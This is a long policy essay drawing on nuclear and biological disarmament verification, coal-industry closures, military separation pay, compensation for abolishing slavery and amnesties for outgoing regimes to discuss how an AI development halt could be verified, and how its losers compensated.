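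Paid work also has a drawback, because it preserves skills. An official at Armscor, South Africa's state arms company, told the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that research on more advanced bombs had helped keep the scientists interested in their work. Safety research during an AI halt might similarly preserve the teams and habits needed to resume development. That risk is worth accepting if researchers would otherwise leave for a secret project. Inspectors can at least interview people whose employer and address they know.

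### South Africa disarms in secret

South Africa had built six complete nuclear devices by the time it ended its weapons programme, and had made the uranium core for a seventh. Its officials describe the devices as a way to bring Western governments to its aid if Soviet-backed forces threatened to overrun it. According to Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, the government planned at first to neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. In a crisis it would tell powers such as the United States privately, and if that failed it might test one underground. Roger Jardine of the African National Congress (ANC), which led the struggle against apartheid, did not believe this was the bombs' only purpose. Many in the ANC thought the government would have used them against black Africans to preserve white rule.

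In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from nearby Angola, and South Africa's nuclear bombs became a liability to a government that wanted to end its isolation. South African History Online notes that some American and British officials believed the government also wanted to keep the weapons from a future ANC government. Most of those involved in the decision denied this, and the surviving documents do not settle the matter.

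The order of events was unusual:

- In November 1989 President F. W. de Klerk's government stopped making weapons, and in February 1990 he ordered staff to dismantle them.
- Between July 1990 and September 1991, staff took the weapons apart, melted down the uranium and drove it by night to the Pelindaba research centre.
- On 10 July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its inspection agreement took effect on 16 September.
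- From 17 to 23 March 1993, on de Klerk's orders, officials destroyed documents about the programme.
- On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told Parliament that the weapons had existed.

The treaty required South Africa to declare the nuclear material it had, but not how it had used that material in the past. Stumpf thought an earlier admission might have brought hostile inspections like those Iraq was then undergoing. Workers at the weapons plant broke up the concrete floor so that the government could plausibly deny everything.

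Inspectors suspected a weapons programme early on because they found so much weapons-grade metal, but they could not prove it. In 1992 they visited a corrugated metal building in the Kalahari desert, which they were told the air force used as a storeroom and workshop. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) states that the inspectors found no evidence of nuclear testing there. South Africa had never tested a bomb at the site, but it had put up the building to hide a shaft meant for testing one.

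### Reconciling the uranium

The inspectors' most important task was to find out whether South Africa had made more weapons uranium than it had declared. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant concentrates it in one stream and leaves a much larger stream of depleted uranium behind. None of it disappears, so the inspectors began with this balance:

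uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in enriched uranium + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

The uranium accounts did not add up. Operators had kept careful records of the enriched uranium but treated the depleted uranium as nearly worthless. More than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium together contained far more uranium-235 than the weapons material did, and nobody had measured their contents accurately. If the cylinders held 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, a 5% error would be 50 kilograms, close to the amount used in one South African bomb (about 55 kilograms).

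Inspectors worked out how much weapons uranium South Africa's enrichment plant could have produced. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who were among the inspectors, describe the method in *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud* (1995). The team went through several thousand operating records to establish, day by day, which parts of the plant had been running, how much uranium had gone in and what had come out. They also studied technical reports on the chemical losses that had reduced the plant's output, and used electricity records, which survived from 1980 onwards, as another check.

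In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from an American government laboratory, one of the inspectors recalls that he made his estimate before he knew what South Africa had declared. This kept him from adjusting it, even unconsciously, to match the declaration. The two amounts were consistent.

At a second plant, which made fuel for power stations, von Baeckmann and colleagues found that the accounts had used nominal figures for the uranium-235 in the waste, which were too low for part of the plant's life. Samples from the cylinders confirmed the higher figures in the operating records, and most of the discrepancy disappeared.

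The investigation took 21 months and depended on luck as well as cooperation. Inspection agreements required plants to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had kept many from the mid-1970s. The IAEA worded its findings carefully, and in a statement about them it admitted the "difficulty, indeed impossibility" of being categorical in such work.

### What the missing records left open

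Some of the missing information mattered little. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that there were no records of how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experimental devices, or of how workers had dismantled the first bomb. South Africa also withheld the names of countries that had sold it uranium.

Other gaps also raised suspicion. South African History Online's *A book claims that SA's Nuclear weapons programme has continued since 1993* describes a 1995 book that alleged there had been 24 devices, some of them by then in Israel or perhaps in the hands of right-wing extremists. President Nelson Mandela saw no reason to believe it, and the uranium figures support him. At 55 kilograms each, 24 bombs would have needed 1,320 kilograms, but the Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the plant produced about 400 kilograms of weapons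 uranium in its lifetime. A more advanced design might have used half as much per bomb, but 24 bombs would still have needed 660 kilograms.

Inspectors cannot draw up such a balance for designs and skills. An independent auditor oversaw the return of the uranium, but Kelley describes the destruction of everything else as haphazard. Staff cut up gun barrels but left other parts in storage, and they paid little attention to computer programs. The inspectors were not much better at keeping records. In 2004, the IAEA could find almost none of its detailed files. It located some in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the next year.

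Repeated inspections built confidence that South Africa had disarmed. Inspectors returned to the main sites in 2004 and saw no sign of nuclear weapons work, and in 2010 the IAEA concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. South Africa still has highly enriched uranium, mostly left over from the weapons, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). The uranium is under inspection, but as long as South Africa keeps it, the country has already completed the slowest part of making a bomb.

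### The hidden Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Much of the Soviet Union's work on biological weapons took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip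 downwind of a military laboratory (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

Western governments had suspected a leak but knew little about the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British teams visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

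Biological weapons are much harder to trace than nuclear ones. The same fermenters make vaccines, and a lethal stock can grow from a tiny sample, so inspectors have no equivalent of the uranium balance to check. Large AI training runs are closer to uranium enrichment because they need specialised equipment and a great deal of electricity. Research into better training methods is closer to biology, since a small team can do it with modest equipment and much of it looks like ordinary computer science. One well-placed defector did more to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme than satellites and treaties did, which is a strong argument for protecting whistleblowers in any AI agreement.

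### Checking an AI halt

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose starts with the chips. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, tip-offs and short-notice inspections.
2. Inspectors track new chips from the few factories that make them.
3. Owners move all but small groups of chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors have continuous physical access and check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones.
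4. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips later take over part of this work and reduce the need for inspections.
5. Inspectors examine permitted medium-sized training runs to see that they use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.
6. Governments interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

Chips are easier to check than uranium in one respect, because inspectors can count them. Uranium is a bulk material that sticks in pipes and escapes as gas, whereas a chip is a single object with a serial number. But knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they did, and for that inspectors need a balance of their own:

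chip-hours available = chip-hours serving users + chip-hours on permitted training + idle chip-hours

Inspectors would then face the same problem as in South Africa. Suppose a facility has 50,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training. In a 30-day month it has 36 million chip-hours available. If inspectors cannot account for 2% of them, the missing time is enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the agreement would ban training. A small error in the hours attributed to serving users, the largest category, could therefore hide a banned training run.

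The methods used in South Africa would also help here. Inspectors could use electricity records as an independent check, estimating a facility's activity before they see what the company declares. Companies would need to start keeping complete logs well before any halt, or inspectors would have no reliable record of which models existed when the halt began.

Secrecy complicates inspections of both weapons and AI. The IAEA did not want its staff to learn how to build a bomb, so only Kelley, who already had clearance from the American weapons programme, examined South Africa's designs. AI inspectors would see valuable training methods and customers' data. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement might expose sensitive information. A small team with security clearances could reduce that risk. So could a device that reports only whether a workload is allowed, though someone would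 have to build one that both sides trusted.

Model weights pose the worst problem. Under the practical definition the IAEA recommended, a bomb part is destroyed if nobody could restore it faster or more cheaply than they could make a new one. By that standard, a developer has destroyed a model only if every copy is gone, because restoring it from a surviving copy costs almost nothing. South Africa could account for its uranium because uranium can't be copied. Inspectors can watch a company delete its weights, but they can only judge how likely it is that another copy survives.

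Supporters of an agreement reply that inspectors do not have to find every file. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, whose supply a handful of companies control, and skills that few people have. A secret project would have to obtain both without anyone noticing. This argument is strong for the largest training runs. It is weaker for stolen weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and weakest for research that might one day let a small number of chips do what now takes thousands.

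### Breakout time

Inspectors can make sure other countries have time to respond when a government decides to cheat openly, though they cannot stop it. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb if it stopped complying today. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to lengthen that time from two or three months to at least a year. It limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of low-enriched uranium, because producing low-enriched uranium takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran's breakout time later fell to weeks.

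For AI, breakout time would be the time needed to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. A rough estimate for a single training run is:

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per day)

With the same chips as before, this gives:

| Chips | Size of training run | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10²² operations | 18 days |
| 16 | 10²⁴ operations | 5 years |
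| 10,000 | 10²⁶ operations | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ operations | 1 month |

The first two rows show why Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 such chips without monitoring. Sixteen chips could quickly complete a training run that requires approval, but would need years to reach the banned level. The last row is more worrying, because a country that expelled the inspectors and seized a large data centre could finish a very large training run within about a month.

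Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model, and better methods could reduce the number. If they cut it to a tenth, the month in the last row would shrink to three days. The strongest permitted models would shorten the time further, because they can help with the research or serve as a starting point for more training. In that sense they resemble Iran's low-enriched uranium. Negotiators could lengthen breakout time by storing or deleting those models or by allowing fewer chips in one place, but either measure would take something useful from people who had broken no rules.

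The target also has to allow for error. If governments need a year to respond and their estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, they should aim for three years. The year has to cover detecting the breach, agreeing that it happened and acting on it. The inspectors in South Africa took 21 months to reach their main conclusions, even though the government answered most of their questions. They were reconstructing 15 years of history, and continuous monitoring of chips would be much faster. Even so, a month of warning would be useful only if governments had agreed beforehand on what counted as a breach and how they would respond.

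## Paying workers, owners and regions that lose

People who expect to lose from a closure can hold it up for years, as the defenders of American military bases did. Governments pay such people to reduce their losses and to get them to stop resisting. These two goals can require paying different people, because the people with the largest losses often have the least power to obstruct. Paying people to leave an industry also speeds up its closure, while paying them to keep working slows it down. West Germany did both in its coal mines for decades.

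### Coal in the Ruhr and in Britain

In 1957 West German hard-coal mines employed about 607,000 people, most of them in the Ruhr, a cluster of industrial cities near the Rhine. Oil and imported coal then undercut the mines. At the end of the 1960s most of the Ruhr's mining companies merged into one, later called RAG. Taxpayers and electricity customers covered much of the gap between its costs and the world price. RAG closed mines one at a time and moved miners to those that remained. From the early 1970s the government also paid older miners an allowance until they could draw a pension. Underground workers could usually get it from age 50.

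In 2007 the German federal government, the mining states, the coal company RAG and the miners' union agreed to end subsidised coal mining by 2018. About 33,000 jobs were left. A miner who was 39 in 2007 would be 50 in 2018, so RAG could shrink mainly through early retirement and transfers. The last Ruhr mine closed in December 2018, and a foundation took over lasting costs such as pumping water out of the old workings.

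Britain closed coal pits fairly peacefully between 1957 and 1970. Mining employment fell from roughly 700,000 to under 300,000, but other employers were hiring and many miners could transfer to another pit. By 1984 more than three million people were unemployed. That March the state-owned National Coal Board announced plans to cut about 20,000 jobs. Most miners went on strike for a year and lost. Britain had about 170 pits and 180,000 miners when the strike began, and fewer than 20 pits and about 10,000 miners when the government privatised the industry in 1994.

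The British government paid the miners who left. In the mid-1980s it offered most of those under 50 a lump sum of £1,000 for each year of service. A man with 20 years of service could leave with £20,000, more than two years' pay, and many accepted.

Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2022) estimated what the miners lost in *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal*. They compared displaced miners with similar manual workers in manufacturing (see their summary in FREE Policy Briefs, *The Cost of Climate Change Policy*, 2022). In the first year, miners' earnings were 80 to 90% lower, largely because many had no job. Those who found one earned 40% less per hour or week than before. The losses were still significant after fifteen years and totalled four to six years of a miner's previous earnings. On those figures, £20,000 covered about half the loss. Some of the fall in wages may reflect the loss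 of extra pay for hard and dangerous work, but that can hardly explain the years without work.

The mining districts also recovered slowly. Christina Beatty, Stephen Fothergill and Ryan Powell calculated in *Twenty Years On* (2007) that by 2004 new jobs for men had replaced only about 60% of the coal jobs lost since 1981. Many former miners had moved on to sickness benefits, so the state kept paying for the closures through the benefits system.

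The Ruhr's coal wind-down protected miners better than it protected the regional economy. RAG, the mining company, largely avoided forced redundancies, and the region, which had no university until the 1960s, now has several. But in 2018 its unemployment rate was still around 9%, against about 5% nationally. Early retirement protects the workers who leave, but it doesn't replace the jobs that younger people would have taken.

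Critics say that Germany paid too much for too long, and the figures largely support them. Estimates of the total subsidy range from well over €100 billion to more than €300 billion, depending on what they include and how they treat inflation. In 2007 the subsidy was around €2.5 billion, or about €75,000 for each remaining job. That was more than most miners earned, so Germany would have spent less by importing the coal and paying all the miners to stay at home. The subsidy also kept RAG training young miners for an industry with no future. Supporters valued a domestic fuel supply, especially after the 1973 oil crisis, but that argument weakened once Germany could buy coal from many friendly countries.

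The criticism applies much less to the early-retirement allowance. Germany could have closed the mines a decade or two sooner, paid the same allowance and still spared its miners most of what happened in Britain. The union accepted each round of closures partly because the closures came slowly, so a faster schedule might have met more resistance.

### A lump sum or yearly payments

After the Cold War the US armed forces shrank from 2.2 million people to 1.6 million. At first they mainly recruited fewer people, but that alone would have left too few experienced staff in later years. From January 1992 to October 1995 they therefore also paid volunteers in mid-career to leave. Asch and Warner (2001), in *An Examination of the Effects of Voluntary Separation Incentives*, set out the choice:

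- lump sum = 15% of annual basic pay × years of service
- yearly payment = 2.5% of annual basic pay × years of service, for twice as many years as the person had served

The lump sum was always six times the yearly payment. Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, studied the choices of more than 65,000 people, and Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, reproduce one of their examples. A member of enlisted rank E-5, a sergeant in the Army, with nine years' service could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for 18 years, which comes to $66,852. If the yearly payments start after a year, the two offers are equal at the interest rate *r* that solves:

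22,283 = 3,714 × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−18] ÷ *r*

The figure is 15.4%, or 19.0% if the first payment comes immediately. Frederick and colleagues give 17.5% as the general figure for the programme.

At the interest rates of the time, about 7%, the sergeant's yearly payments were worth between $37,000 and $40,000, far more than the lump sum. Yet over 90% of enlisted personnel and more than half of officers took the lump sum. The government paid out $2.5 billion, when the yearly payments would have cost it the equivalent of $4.2 billion.

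Impatience is only part of the explanation. The yearly payments did not rise with inflation, and anyone who took them had to stay in the reserves until the payments ended, whereas the lump sum required only three years. *An Analysis of Personal Discount Rates* (Francis 1993) adds that people often cannot borrow at close to the market rate, so someone with debts or a family to move may sensibly want cash. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, points to a later choice about retirement pay that implied an average discount rate of only 5.7%. Service members made that choice in their fifteenth year, while planning for retirement. Having more warning may have helped them to be patient, though they were also further into their careers than many who left in the 1990s.

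Asch and Warner compared eligible and ineligible Army personnel in 1992 and 1989 and found that the offer roughly doubled the departure rate among those eligible, raising it by 13 percentage points. But about half of those who took the money would have left anyway. If each received the sergeant's $22,283, the Army paid about $44,600 for each extra departure. An earlier study of the Navy and Air Force estimated that only one taker in 12 left because of the money, which would raise the cost to about $267,000. Asch and Warner also had to separate the effect of the money from the fear of dismissal, since soldiers knew the Army might force people out if too few volunteered.

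These choices complicate the idea of paying AI researchers over many years to stay out of forbidden work. A dollar due in ten years is worth 20 cents today to someone who discounts the future at 17.5% a year. Rich researchers are probably more patient than sergeants with young families, but a government would still get more for its money by concentrating payments in the years when the danger is greatest.

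### What retraining achieved

Most displaced workers will need another job, even if they are compensated for losing the old one. In the United States, the largest and longest-running attempt to retrain them was Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people whose employers had lost business to imports or moved work abroad. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) presents a way to measure its effects. The Department of Labor assigned each group of laid-off workers to an investigator, who decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. Some investigators approved more applications than others, so similar groups could get different decisions by chance.

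Approved workers could get about $10,000 a year for two years of training and $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers through census records. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In the areas with the highest unemployment, retrained workers were also more likely to change industry or move away.

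The yearly advantage shrank to zero by the end of the decade. Hyman thinks the skills went out of date, since most of the courses were short and vocational. After accounting for the cost of training, benefits and lost income, the programme returned between 0 and 9.1% a year. He regards that as a lower bound because some approved workers never used the help. The result is most reliable for borderline cases, where the choice of investigator determined whether a worker was approved, and less reliable for workers whom any investigator would have approved.

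A 2012 evaluation by Peter Schochet and colleagues was much less favourable. It matched participants with other unemployed people and found little benefit after four years. But the participants finished their courses during a deep recession, and they may have had worse prospects from the start. Hyman's method deals with the difference in prospects, and his longer period reduces the effect of the recession, so his estimate deserves more weight.

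The programme's more basic weakness was that it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). It has accepted no new groups of workers since July 2022, when its authorisation lapsed. Its wage insurance may deserve copying. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could claim part of the difference in pay for up to two years. Unlike unemployment benefit, which stops when people find a job, wage insurance pays them for taking one. Economists who compared people just above and just below the age limit found that it got eligible workers back to work sooner.

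### Paying slave owners

Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its colonies shows that compensation need not follow loss or merit. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 gave slave owners £20 million, about 40% of annual government spending. That came to about £25 for each of some 800,000 enslaved people, who received nothing. Most of them also had to help compensate their former owners by working for them without pay for much of the week, under a system called apprenticeship. Parliament had planned up to six years of this for field workers, but the system ended in 1838 after protests.

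The people with the strongest claim to compensation were those whose labour and liberty the owners had taken. The owners lost what the law then recognised as property, but the law was wrong to recognise it. The size of the payment to the owners reflected bargaining power. Ministers first proposed a loan of £15 million, but the planters and merchants, who had many allies in Parliament, got it turned into a larger gift.

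The best defence of the payment is that it won votes in Parliament for abolition. Refusing to pay the owners might have left 800,000 people enslaved for years longer, and each extra year would have been a terrible harm. The United States ended slavery through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, though it is uncertain how much compensation could have done to prevent that war. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal compensation to slave states that had stayed in the Union, and they turned it down.

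Even if Parliament had to pay British slave owners to end slavery, that did not justify paying the enslaved nothing. A government may sometimes have to pay people who deserve no money in order to end a great wrong. It should then treat the payment as the price of their consent, keep it as low as it can, and decide separately what it owes the people they harmed. Parliament instead decided both matters together, based on the owners' political strength.

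An AI slowdown carries a political danger similar to the one with slave owners, though AI companies and their investors are not morally comparable to them. A few well-organised companies can bargain over the slowdown, while millions of office workers have no representation in the talks.

### Workers who lose from faster AI

Workers would mostly claim compensation if AI development continued quickly, and investors if the government slowed it down. A slowdown might reduce workers' claims by giving them more time to adjust, but it would hurt some workers, such as builders who lose work when a company cancels a data centre.

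The evidence of lost jobs so far is limited but worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement across the economy in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The comparison does not prove that AI caused all of the difference, since the exposed occupations may have had other troubles.

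Many of those who lose out may never have been hired. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. Researchers attributed the gap to people whom employers never hired, with AI as a possible cause. A graduate who cannot find a first job has no employer to pay severance and no layoff to report to a programme like Trade Adjustment Assistance. Help for this group would have to take another form, such as a subsidy for firms that hire beginners.

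Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, asked who would cope worst with losing a job. They scored 356 occupations on four equally weighted factors: workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, how many jobs there are nearby, and how many workers are 55 or older. They then compared the scores with a standard measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could help with.

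Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as web design and financial analysis. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for that capacity. Many are secretaries, receptionists and office clerks. If all 6.1 million lost their jobs and received two years of help at the rates in Hyman's study, or $50,000 each, it would cost $305 billion. The actual cost is likely to be smaller because exposure often changes a job without ending it.

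These workers are also spread out. Across 927 American urban areas, the vulnerable share is usually between 3.1 and 5.2%, with the highest values in college towns and state capitals. In the Ruhr, a government could put a university in the middle of the affected region. Policies like that would miss most of these workers, so help would have to go to individuals wherever they live.

Manning and Aguirre warn that their index relies on how past job losses turned out. If AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations at once, transferable skills would help much less. The index also treats an older workforce as a disadvantage, while the damage Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured has fallen on young workers. Both could be right, because firms can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, and an older secretary who loses a job may find it harder to get another.

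Workers who lose work should receive support without having to prove that AI was the cause. Investigators already found it hard to decide whether imports had closed a factory, and an office that leaves posts unfilled after buying new software will often have several reasons for doing so. Wage insurance suits this approach because administrators need to know only a worker's old and new wages. Long courses in one office skill are risky because nobody knows which tasks AI will take over next.

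Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, suggests paying for such help with a tax on AI use or capital gains, and putting some of the revenue into a permanent fund like those Norway and Alaska built from oil. Those who gain from AI would then pay those who lose. But a fund takes years to grow, so the government would have to borrow at first to help workers who lose their jobs before then.

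### Investors who lose from slower AI

The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. A slowdown could leave chip makers with cancelled orders, landlords with empty buildings, and power companies with plants nobody needs.

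Suppose that a slowdown delayed all the income from $3 trillion of assets by one year. At a discount rate of 10%, their value would fall by:

$3 trillion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.1) = about $270 billion

That is close to the bill for the 6.1 million vulnerable workers. The actual loss would depend on the policy's design. Under a cap on research compute, most data centres would still earn money from customers. A halt that also limited chips would cause much larger losses, especially since chips lose their value within a few years.

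Investors have a weak claim on taxpayers for most of this loss. They bought shares knowing that AI might disappoint or that governments might restrict it, and calls for a pause have been public since 2023. They would have kept the profits if things had gone well. Suppliers can often claim cancellation fees from their customers. American courts do not usually make the government pay when a regulation only lowers the value of a business, but the exceptions matter more for AI. A government that seized chips would probably have to pay for them, and one that had promised a company freedom from future limits could face claims like those from the buyers of failing thrifts.

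A government might still pay companies to accept a slowdown, because companies with $3 trillion at stake can lobby and sue for years, and a slowdown that starts two years late may achieve little. If it does pay, the German experience is a reason to fund only their exit from the business, never the upkeep of idle capacity. Subsidies that kept idle chip factories and data centres in working order would preserve the capacity that could restart a race, just as coal subsidies kept RAG training miners. Buying out a contract once, or paying to convert a building to other uses, would avoid that.

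Any such compensation offer should also exclude commitments made after a fixed date, ideally the day the government first announces the offer. Otherwise companies could sign new leases and order more chips knowing that taxpayers would bear the loss, and the offer would speed up the construction it was meant to slow.

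## Guarantees for people who give up power

Money can replace lost wages or property, but some people hold on to power because it protects them. A ruler who has jailed or killed opponents may expect prison after stepping down. Successors can promise immunity and mean it, but they will have less reason to keep their word once they control the police and the courts. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise would benefit both sides now, but one side knows the other will later gain by breaking it.

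### What a ruler has to weigh

If *p* is the chance that the successors keep their promise, a ruler does better by leaving when:

*p* × value of safe retirement − (1 − *p*) × cost of punishment > value of staying

Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 points, a safe retirement at 50, and prison at -100. An attempt to stay has a 60% chance of success and otherwise ends in prison.

| Choice | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Expected value |
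|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, with a 60% chance of success | 100 | −100 | 20 |
| Leave, with a promise that is 70% likely to hold | 50 | −100 | 5 |
| Leave, with a promise that is 90% likely to hold | 50 | −100 | 35 |
| Leave, with a 70% promise and safe exile as a fallback | 50 | −25 | 27.5 |

This ruler will leave only if the promise is more than 80% likely to hold, or if something makes the worst outcome less severe. The successors may be sincere because they are desperate to avoid a civil war, but that does not help much if a later government can withdraw the promise.

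### South Africa, Spain and Chile

South Africa's white-minority government controlled an army, a police force and a civil service that could all have obstructed majority rule. In 1992 Joe Slovo, who chaired the South African Communist Party, an ally of the ANC, proposed "sunset clauses", concessions that would expire. The ANC accepted the idea in November, and negotiators wrote it into the interim constitution of 1993. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a share of cabinet posts, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. F. W. de Klerk's National Party won 82 seats in 1994, so he became a deputy president. Power-sharing was to last until 1999, but his party left the government in 1996.

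South African public servants kept their posts and pensions through the transition, subject to later reorganisation. In Iraq, the occupiers dismissed senior Baathists without any such assurance. The South African negotiators also agreed on 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect, and had a new Constitutional Court check that it did. The court rejected the first draft in 1996, which showed that the new majority could not simply rewrite the deal.

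South Africa's new government had to pay the old officials while it recruited its own, which slowed change in the civil service. It also offered amnesty to people who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes. Most of the roughly 7,000 applicants did not receive it, but prosecutors pursued very few of the cases that the Truth and Reconciliation Commission passed to them. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether political interference had blocked those cases.

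In Spain the opposition wanted an amnesty too, because Francisco Franco's dictatorship had left behind political prisoners and exiles. The first freely elected parliament since 1936 passed an amnesty law in October 1977 by 296 votes to 2. It covered opponents of the dictatorship, including some who had killed, and officials who had carried out its repression. Because both sides gained, the new politicians had their own reasons to support it.

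The Spanish amnesty had no end date and has kept almost all of the dictatorship's crimes out of court. In 2008, when more than 100,000 people were still missing from the civil war and its aftermath, the judge Baltasar Garzón opened an investigation. The Supreme Court later acquitted him of abusing his office but held that he should not have opened the investigation. A 2022 law made the state responsible for finding the bodies but did not repeal the amnesty. Immunity also did not make the whole army loyal, since officers seized parliament in a failed coup in 1981.

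Chile's military wrote many of its own guarantees. In October 1988, 56% of voters rejected another eight years under General Augusto Pinochet, but he remained president until March 1990. He stayed on as army commander until 1998, and the elected president could not dismiss him from that post. He then became a senator for life. The armed forces received 10% of the state copper company's export revenue, and a 1978 decree protected them from prosecution for most crimes of the dictatorship's first four and a half years. The constitution also provided for nine appointed senators, so Pinochet's opponents lacked a Senate majority even though they won 22 of the 38 elected seats.

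These guarantees held because the army could still threaten the government. In May 1993, soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace after an inquiry into army payments to Pinochet's son came back into the news. Chile did not abolish the appointed seats or let presidents dismiss military commanders until 2005, and it replaced the copper law only in 2019.

Immunity for the dictatorship's crimes eroded sooner. British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998 at the request of Garzón, a Spanish judge who was not bound by Chile's promise. Chilean courts also began to treat unsolved disappearances as ongoing kidnappings, which the amnesty did not cover. Many officers went to prison, though Pinochet died in 2006 without a conviction.

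All three countries avoided a civil war, and nobody can know whether tougher terms would have caused one. South Africa's power-sharing is the best model of the three because it reassured the losers during the most dangerous years and then expired. Chileans, by contrast, had to win a new political fight to remove each privilege.

### How autocracies end

Judging whether departing rulers can usually expect safety requires a larger sample. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, collected data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules that determine who can belong to the small group making the main decisions. A regime can therefore survive the fall of its dictator, and about half the time it did. When a regime ended, another autocracy replaced it more often than a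 democracy did.

They combined these data with records of what happened to each leader immediately after losing office:

| Fate of leaders who fell with their regime | New autocracy followed | Democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 14% | 6% |
| Jailed | 22% | 11% |
| Exiled | 38% | 23% |
| None of these | 27% | 60% |

The odds also depended on the kind of regime. When democracy followed, 80% of leaders from regimes run by a dominant party escaped all three punishments, as did 63% of military rulers. Only 36% of personalist dictators, whom neither a party nor the army could restrain, escaped them. Geddes and colleagues suggest that personalist regimes leave no strong party or professional army to enforce a promise of immunity. That would help explain why force ended more than 80% of these regimes, and why an outside mediator may need to offer a personalist dictator safe exile.

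Nearly three-quarters of regimes that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that ended through coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions.

These percentages do not show that negotiation causes democracy. Geddes and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for other differences between countries, and they note that the conditions that produce personalist rule may also hinder democracy later. Rulers may also negotiate because they already have little to fear. The table leaves out rulers who stayed in power out of fear. It also records only immediate fates, so it would not include an arrest like Pinochet's, which came eight years after he left the presidency.

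### Should one AI company close itself?

Most AI executives, unlike many dictators, would have little reason to fear prison if they stopped. Their commitment problem is mainly with each other. A company that stops first gives up revenue and influence, and its rivals may break their promises to follow.

*A frontier AI company should shut down* (2026) argues that one company should close and announce that AI could end the human race and that nobody knows how to make it safe. Governments would find this warning hard to dismiss as marketing, because the company would be giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals who say they would slow down if others did would also have an example to follow. The essay says that a shutdown would probably not solve the coordination problem by itself, and that no company is likely to do it.

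One of several readers who objected to the essay imagined a rival chief executive telling investors that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had closed, and that his own company knew how to build it safely. This objection is serious because the leading companies are so close together that closing one would directly delay AI development very little. Nearly all the benefit would have to come from the signal, and some people would conclude that the company had closed because it was losing. The leader's closure would send the clearest signal, but Amodei believes a leading company is also best placed to pull the others towards safer practices.

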